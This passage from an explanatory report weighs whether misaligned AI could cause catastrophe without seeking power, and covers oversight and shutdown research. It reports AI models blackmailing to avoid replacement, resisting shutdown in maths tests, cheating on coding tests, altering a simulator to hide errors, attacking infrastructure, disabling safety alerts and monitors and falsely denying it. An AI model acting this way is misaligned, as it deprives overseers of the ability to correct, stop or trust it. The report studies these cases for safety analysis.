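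However, most of the evidence from Betley and colleagues consists of models' answers to questions. A model that writes that AI should rule the world hasn't tried to rule it, and it may be playing a character. The sabotage in Anthropic's experiment is more convincing because the model did it while working on a task, although the researchers had designed the training to make cheating easy.

### How common is this in ordinary use?

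Nearly all these cases come from tests, training or internal use, often with weaker safeguards than customers get. OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tasks after the attack and found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on those tasks, so most were not among the 1,200 that communicated. The agents that caused most of the trouble used an unusually large amount of reasoning on tasks they couldn't complete.

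Even if failures were a hundred times rarer in ordinary use than in tests, a company that ran enough agents would still have many of them. If one run in 50 went wrong during a test and one in 5,000 in ordinary use, a company that ran a million agents a day would have 200 failures a day. Most would probably be harmless, but that would depend on what the agents controlled.

Counts of reported incidents are hard to turn into rates. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days up to 7 August 2026, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. People were using far more agents than before and paying more attention to their failures, so the increase doesn't show that individual agents were getting worse. Many incidents may also have gone unnoticed. OpenAI took months to discover two incidents that it rated as critical,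 according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

Developers have usually rated the catastrophic risk from existing models as low. In an October 2025 report, Anthropic judged that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk of Claude Opus 4 taking misaligned actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. OpenAI was less reassuring after the Hugging Face attack, calling it a "warning shot" and saying that its models' abilities now made loss-of-control incidents possible. The companies making these judgements have a commercial interest in them, but also have access to evidence that outsiders lack.

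### Would more capable systems behave the same way?

No current system is known to have had a realistic chance of taking power from humanity, so the fact that none has tried is weak evidence. The cases can't show how a system would behave if it had that chance. Carlsmith's example of the billion-dollar cheque suggests that a system might want power only once it is easy to get.

Tests can also become less informative as systems improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already recognised the blackmail scenario, and a more capable model might recognise tests that seem realistic to us. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. In response, OpenAI paused access to the model until it had improved its tests and monitoring.

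More capable systems might also be safer in some respects. If agents attack other companies partly because they are stuck on impossible tasks, better agents might recognise sooner that a task is impossible and say so. OpenAI is now trying to reward agents for doing this. But a better agent could find a way to cheat that today's agents would miss and that people would find harder to detect.

The known cases probably under-represent harm without power-seeking. People notice when an agent breaks into another company's systems, and they publish a report on misalignment. If an agent uses only the access it has and makes a bad decision about medical supplies or loans, they may blame a software error or never notice. Nearly all the public evidence also comes from systems that could do only limited damage, so we can learn something from it about their motives but very little about how much harm the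 same motives would cause in a system that controlled a power grid.

The table gives the most likely source of the behaviour in each case. Even when a classification is fairly certain for the models involved, it may not apply to other models.

| Case | Most likely source | Did the system seek power? | Confidence in the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks in *Agentic Misalignment* with only a conflict of goals | Pursuit of the assigned goal | No | Moderate: the researchers varied the cause, but the model may have been playing a role |
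| Blackmail with only a threat of replacement | Self-preservation, or playing a role | Yes, to stay on | Low: the scenario suggests the motive to the model |
| Cheating on coding tests | Pursuit of a high score | Usually not | High: the benefit is clear and survival is irrelevant |
| The Hugging Face attack | Pursuit of a pass, with access as a means | Yes | High for the wish to pass, moderate for each agent's reasons |
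| Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real business | Pursuit of the task against the wrong target | Probably only as the task required | Moderate: it depends on what the model knew |
| Safety alerts switched off on 3 October | An instruction taken too far, or avoidance of monitoring | Unclear | Low: OpenAI hasn't settled on an explanation |
| Monitor removed three days later | Unknown | Unclear | Very low: the false denial fits several explanations |
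| ROME's attempts to mine cryptocurrency | Acquisition of resources, for unknown reasons | Apparently | Low: the behaviour is clear but its purpose isn't |
| Scripts to copy email secretly | Possibly a side effect of training | Unclear | Low: OpenAI is uncertain and the agent never ran them |
| Emergent misalignment | A side effect of training | Sometimes in words, rarely in actions | High that training caused it, low about what the models wanted |

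## If the system does not resist, why could people not stop it in time?

A system that sends patients the wrong drugs can do so only while it is running. If it does not seek survival or power, someone can switch it off, and engineers can fix its goal before turning it back on. This is the best argument that a misaligned system isn't very dangerous unless it seeks power. It is also the main reason Carlsmith doubts that a system that doesn't seek power would cause an existential catastrophe.

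People often say we could just switch off any AI that became dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the usual reply, that shutting a system down may be harder than it looks. But that reply mostly depends on the system resisting, and a system with no reason to stay on wouldn't resist to protect itself. It could reach only what people had given it access to, and they could take that access away. It would be like a faulty lift, which may kill several people before inspectors close it but doesn't threaten civilisation.

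But a system can tolerate being shut down without helping people do it. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues listed four requirements for a *corrigible* system. It should tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive them, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops. A system that doesn't care whether it stays on has no reason to guard its off switch, but it may also have no reason to repair the switch if it breaks.

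### Who would notice the problem?

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) sorts the ways humanity could survive powerful AI into four "survival stories". In the first, scientific barriers stop people from building such systems. In the second, a ban does. In the third, the systems' own goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the fourth, *oversight*, people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

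In a later reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give some reasons for optimism about oversight. Weaker AI systems may be able to control stronger ones, an approach called *scalable oversight*. Each time developers build a capable system they can trust, they use it to test the next one, so people never have to check the most capable system unaided. Cappelen and colleagues treat whether this will work as an open empirical question, and suggest estimating its chances from the track record of existing techniques. They also accept the philosopher Leonard Dung's suggestion that, in a world with many superhuman systems, the aligned ones might constrain the misaligned ones. They warn that this could fail if the misaligned systems were more capable, or if destroying humanity were easy even with aligned systems around.

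Oversight should work better on a system that doesn't resist. The checker doesn't have to outwit a system that is trying to survive, and people can easily disable the system once they have found the problem. The remaining difficulty is finding it. A system that poisons a water supply as a side effect doesn't aim to harm anyone, so a checker that looks for hostile plans won't find any. The checker has to look for bad consequences, which requires knowing which consequences people care about.

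Oversight also has to keep working for a very long time. Cappelen and colleagues consider failures over thousands of years. If overseers had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of missing something fatal, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 years.

### What regular correction can guarantee

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a system with a fixed goal can reduce everything the goal leaves out to its minimum. They also studied a case in which a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the system's goal, replaces it or switches the system off.

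In the worst case, this doesn't help. Between two checks, the ranking system in the paper's website example could destroy a huge amount of well-being to gain a tiny amount of revenue, since only revenue counts towards its score. According to Proposition 3, people who want the best guarantee against the worst possible behaviour should switch the system off immediately, which leaves them no better or worse off.

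Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsatisfying, and they add the assumption that the system is *efficient*. Roughly, this means that it wastes nothing. It may give up some diversity to get more revenue, but it won't give up more diversity than it needs to. People must also choose the goal carefully at each check. It should mention the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*:

sensitivity = (∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*).

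The top of the fraction is how much true value rises when attribute *i* increases slightly, and the bottom is how much of the limited resources that increase uses. So the sensitive attributes are the ones where slightly more resources would currently do people the most good.

In the website example, the ranking starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being. The sensitivities are 1/2 for the first pair and 1/14 for the second, so revenue and engagement are the right things to ask for. As the system raises revenue and engagement, the sensitivities move closer together until they meet at 1/10, when all four attributes are at 5 units and true value peaks at 20.

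According to Proposition 4, people benefit in every interval between checks if the system moves slowly enough. The goal they set at one check is a good guide only near the state of the world at that time, so the system must stay near that state until the next check. Suppose people check the website once a week. If the system needs four weeks to bring all the attributes to 5, they can see the sensitivities meeting and stop it there. If it finishes optimising in a day, they come back to a website with no diversity or well-being, and true value has fallen from 16 to 14.1.

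Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the system must also not hinder people from changing its goal. A system that doesn't resist meets this condition, but the guarantee depends on several others. Besides the limit on speed, the person must be able to see the whole state of the world, including everything the goal leaves out. The system must be able to raise an attribute again after lowering it, if there are resources to spare. And switching the system off must freeze the world in its present state.

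A system could do its damage before anyone reacts, or do damage that nobody can repair. The people checking the system might be unable to see the harm. People could also depend on the system so much that switching it off would itself be a disaster.

### Too fast to stop

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of the program that sent its orders to the stock market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the program's eight servers. Old code on that server came back into use. The old code was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's request, but an earlier change had disabled the part that counted the shares.

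While handling 212 customer orders, the program sent millions of orders of its own. In about 45 minutes, it traded more than 397 million shares and left Knight with billions of dollars in unwanted positions. The company lost more than $460 million on them.

This was a software fault, not a misaligned goal, and the program wasn't intelligent. But it shows that people can fail to stop a system in time even when it doesn't resist. Knight's staff could have disconnected the program at any time. Before the market opened, they had received 97 automatic emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it behaved strangely, so its engineers looked for the fault while it was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and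 those servers started making the same mistake.

Knight's losses were also avoidable. The SEC found that the company hadn't linked its trading to limits that would have stopped it automatically, although one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some strategies. An automatic limit works even if no one is awake or understands what is happening. Much faster AI systems could therefore be reasonably safe if people put equally fast limits on them.

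Automatic limits react only to what somebody has chosen to measure. A runaway number of orders is easy to count, but the limits won't react if a system that controls a chemical plant is slowly making its product toxic in a way nobody has thought to test for. Speed makes the harm larger only if the system controls something large. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, yet the damage fell mainly on Knight, and the wider market recovered.

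### Too late to undo

Switching off a system stops it from doing anything else, but doesn't reverse what it has already done. Suppose a government puts a system in charge of eliminating a mosquito-borne disease. The system releases mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. If the drive turns out to kill off an insect that crops depend on, the government can switch the system off immediately, but the mosquitoes will keep breeding and spreading the drive.

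The dangerous actions here are those that start a process that can continue without the system, such as releasing a virus or starting a war. In 1960, Wiener warned about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people don't have the information to intervene before the action is complete. He thought we had better be quite sure that the purpose of such machines is the one we really want.

A system that doesn't seek power could cause an existential catastrophe most directly by doing something irreversible, because a single action may be enough. The system wouldn't need a long plan, and it wouldn't have to survive afterward. A system that aimed to eliminate a disease regardless of the consequences, and that ran a laboratory able to make contagious viruses, might have both a reason and an opportunity to take such an action.

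This would probably be rare. Most irreversible mistakes are small, and few actions available to anyone could kill everybody. People also tend to add checks before doing something they can't undo. They can require several signatures, test a gene drive on an isolated island first, or refuse to let a machine make the decision. These measures work much better on a system that doesn't try to get round them. But they only protect us from actions that people recognise as irreversible, and the system may have no reason to point out the ones people miss.

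### When the harm doesn't show

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slower kind of failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part of the essay, he argues that machine learning makes it much easier to achieve goals we can measure quickly than goals we can't. For example, it can help someone persuade a voter, because we can see which messages work. It is much worse at helping that voter work out what would be best for society, because we can't quickly check the answer.

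His other examples include reducing reported crime instead of preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction instead of helping them live well. As optimisation gets stronger, the measured results diverge from the real goals. People notice some of the problems and improve the measures, but this work becomes too complicated for them, so they hand more of it to machines that they judge by other measures. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Countries that slowed down would fall behind, and the systems would be good at making things look prosperous.

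None of these systems has to seek power for itself. The second part of the essay covers a separate case, systems that do seek influence. The first part is closer to Marklund and colleagues' coding agent, which altered the simulator that should have revealed its mistakes. The agent hid the danger to get a better score, not to avoid correction, but the engineers were as badly informed as if it had been trying to avoid correction.

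The economist Robin Hanson objected in the same year that this is a familiar problem. Companies and voters have always relied on agents with interests of their own, and economists have studied these relationships for decades without finding that the losses become extreme when the agent is cleverer than the person it works for. In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed that research and concluded that it provides little evidence either way, because its models rarely include an agent far more capable than its employer. Hanson is right that the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts something worse than ordinary bad management. But the ordinary version depends on people eventually being able to judge results, by living with them or by asking another expert, and Christiano's worry is greatest where people can't judge them.

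People can also fail to notice harm because each part of it is small. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* AI risks, in which one overwhelming event destroys humanity or its prospects, from *accumulative* ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption gradually weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock it would once have survived.

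According to Cappelen and colleagues, Vredenburgh used this distinction to argue that precaution works badly against accumulative risks, because no single year of AI development looks dangerous enough to stop. They agree with her about the politics. But they say that in principle, a careful decision-maker would also consider how this year's AI makes next year's harder to avoid, and would notice when the total risk exceeded an acceptable level. They add that their model already covers the possibility that fairly weak AI systems could drive people extinct over hundreds of years.

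They are more doubtful about another of Vredenburgh's possibilities, that people survive but live badly for a very long time. They think AI systems that controlled people would seemingly have to intend this outcome, and that a system competing with people for resources would probably push them below subsistence, not leave them just above it. This seems right for a system that competes for people's resources, but not for one whose score depends on people. If a system's goal is to keep as many people as possible watching videos, it needs them alive but not happy, so people could live in misery that nobody intended, and the system would have no reason to let them die out.

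The weakest part of the accumulative argument is the claim that small harms would compound. Societies routinely repair a great deal of damage, and some harms provoke a backlash that prevents worse ones. For the result to be existential, AI would have to weaken people's resilience faster than they could rebuild it. Kasirzadeh gives a plausible account of how this could happen, but that doesn't show it is likely.

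### When people need the system

Suppose that a system runs a country's power grid, and a flaw in its goal kills 100 people a year. If people find the flaw in the first year, the old control-room staff can take over within hours. After twenty years, those staff have retired, the grid has grown too complicated to run by hand, and a sudden shutdown would kill thousands. People would then be right not to switch the system off immediately, even though they know what is wrong and the system isn't stopping them.

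People could replace the system gradually, so dependence usually delays correction rather than making it impossible, but someone has to pay for the replacement. Cappelen and colleagues describe *points of no return*, as wider use of AI throughout the economy makes it harder to get rid of. They know of no good historical example of worker unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a field, though they mention that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law that came partly from such worries. A ban in one country also does little to limit AI in others, and countries that keep using it can expect to grow faster.

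In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that dependence on AI could eventually lead humanity to lose control over its future. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to respond to what people want. If AI does most of the work, these reasons weaken. As people lose economic influence, they find it harder to defend their political influence, and vice versa. No AI system has to plan this. Individuals and companies keep choosing the cheaper or more effective option, and those that refuse fall behind.

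Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that people could be disempowered this way if developers had learned, at little extra cost, to make each AI system do what its user intends. Everyone could then ask a trustworthy adviser whether they were losing influence and how to keep it. This is a serious objection to the claim that disempowerment could happen even with well-aligned systems. It is weaker here because this report is about systems with misaligned goals, and an adviser that aims to please its user might not be much use.

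However, Kulveit and colleagues may not be describing a danger without power-seeking. The companies and states that use the AI systems in their argument often want power, even if the systems themselves don't. A system that seeks nothing for itself can still gather enormous power for its owner. So the argument better supports the claim that people could lose control without any *AI system* seeking power than the claim that they could lose it without anyone seeking power.

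### The robot that fetches coffee

So far the system has had no reason to avoid shutdown. By contrast, the robot in Russell's best-known example in *Human Compatible* has a reason to disable its off switch. It has been told to fetch the coffee and, like Omohundro's chess robot, can't do its job if it is switched off.

Russell uses the robot to argue that nearly any goal would have this effect, but his reasoning works for the goal of fetching coffee even if it fails for most other goals. The single-system reading of our question excludes such a robot by assumption, but the general reading doesn't.

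The robot's reason to avoid shutdown may be quite weak, and it lasts only until the coffee arrives. If the robot's only goal is to get the coffee delivered, and a second robot can finish the job, shutdown barely affects that goal. Other goals could also outweigh this reason, just as Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing a bank. A robot that cares about its owner's wishes might therefore stop when she asks. Thorstad adds that survival would matter in an existential catastrophe only if the robot's goals favoured staying on even though the catastrophe would ruin many other things it might value.

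Thorstad discusses a test much like the coffee case. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, still managed to go on to further problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

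Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that three leading models completely stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down. The models also did not resist when told that the shutdown was meant to wipe them out and replace them with a more capable system. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more then. The models seem to have been trying to finish the maths, which fits Russell's robot much better than a general drive to survive. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake in the test. The models also date from 2025.

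### Could a shutdown request change the robot's mind?

Russell's own remedy is to make the robot unsure of what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), he and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel showed that such a robot can have a reason to let people stop it. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its plan is worth 40 to its owner and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −60. Going ahead is worth 10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. But if the owner knows which case it is, she will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Leaving the decision to her is worth 28 on average, so the robot does not disable its off switch.

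Thorstad makes a similar point using the example of his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when he asks. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and a system that cares about avoiding disasters would take it seriously.

Sven Neth doubts that uncertainty guarantees this behaviour. The system might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not be certain of learning what people really want. More basically, the system has to care about people's preferences. Russell's original robot learns from its owner's request that she no longer wants coffee, but its goal is to deliver coffee, not to satisfy her. Thorstad says that defenders of the shutdown problem must argue that future systems will be this indifferent to people. He is right that they need an argument, since a slightly misaligned system might still listen.

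### Would indifference or a wish for shutdown be enough?

Designers could instead try to build a system that has no preference about shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved theorems that show why this is delicate. He considers an agent that can press its own shutdown button, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. Under conditions that look innocuous, the agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. It leaves the button alone only if it likes the two prospects equally, and a small change in either could make it prefer one.

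One of these conditions is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the shutdown button to get them. Thorstad objects that an agent that respects people's wishes would care whether it tampered with the button after someone had asked it to stop. That may be a good reason to hope some systems will accept shutdown, but it gives designers no method for building one that does.

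Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others have since trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. Thorstad thinks this sacrifices too much usefulness. In a small simulated world, the agent has two steps to collect coins, and moving onto a button gives it three more. An ordinary agent moves onto the button if it can collect more coins that way. An ideally neutral agent does so only half the time, however many coins it misses as a result. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely other capable systems are to resist being stopped.

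Even making a system perfectly indifferent to being shut down would prevent only the harm that comes from resistance. Knight Capital's trading program had no preference about being on or off, and it still lost $460 million.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) go further and propose systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get any use out of such a system, people have to make shutdown hard to reach. For example, they could keep the button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and promise to open it once the system has finished its work. If the system learned to break the lock, it would switch itself off.

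The safe then serves as a tripwire. If the system learns to hack, it shuts itself down without anyone having to notice, which could be an advantage when people react too slowly. Goldstein and Robinson also think that shutdown is easier to specify than human flourishing, and that a system that has shut down can't keep using resources to make sure it has succeeded.

Soares and colleagues worried that a system like this would manipulate people into switching it off, for example by behaving so badly that they had no choice. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make bad behaviour a poor way to reach the goal, perhaps by slowing the system almost to a stop without letting it reach its goal. If the first attempt fails, the designers can try again with a better design. This is reasonable if the system only produces disturbing pictures, but much less so if it does something irreversible.

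Goldstein and Robinson themselves mention some stranger dangers of a system that wants only to stop existing. If it had access to a bomb, it might use it because that was the quickest way to destroy itself, killing a large number of people as a side effect. If it regarded its copies as parts of itself, it might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that they were all gone. It might also resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

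The arrangement also still needs a good proxy objective. Suppose people promise to shut the system down once it has cured 1,000 patients, and they count a patient as cured when a test comes back clear. The system then has an incentive to get 1,000 clear tests as fast as possible, regardless of how the patients are a month later, because it will be off by then.
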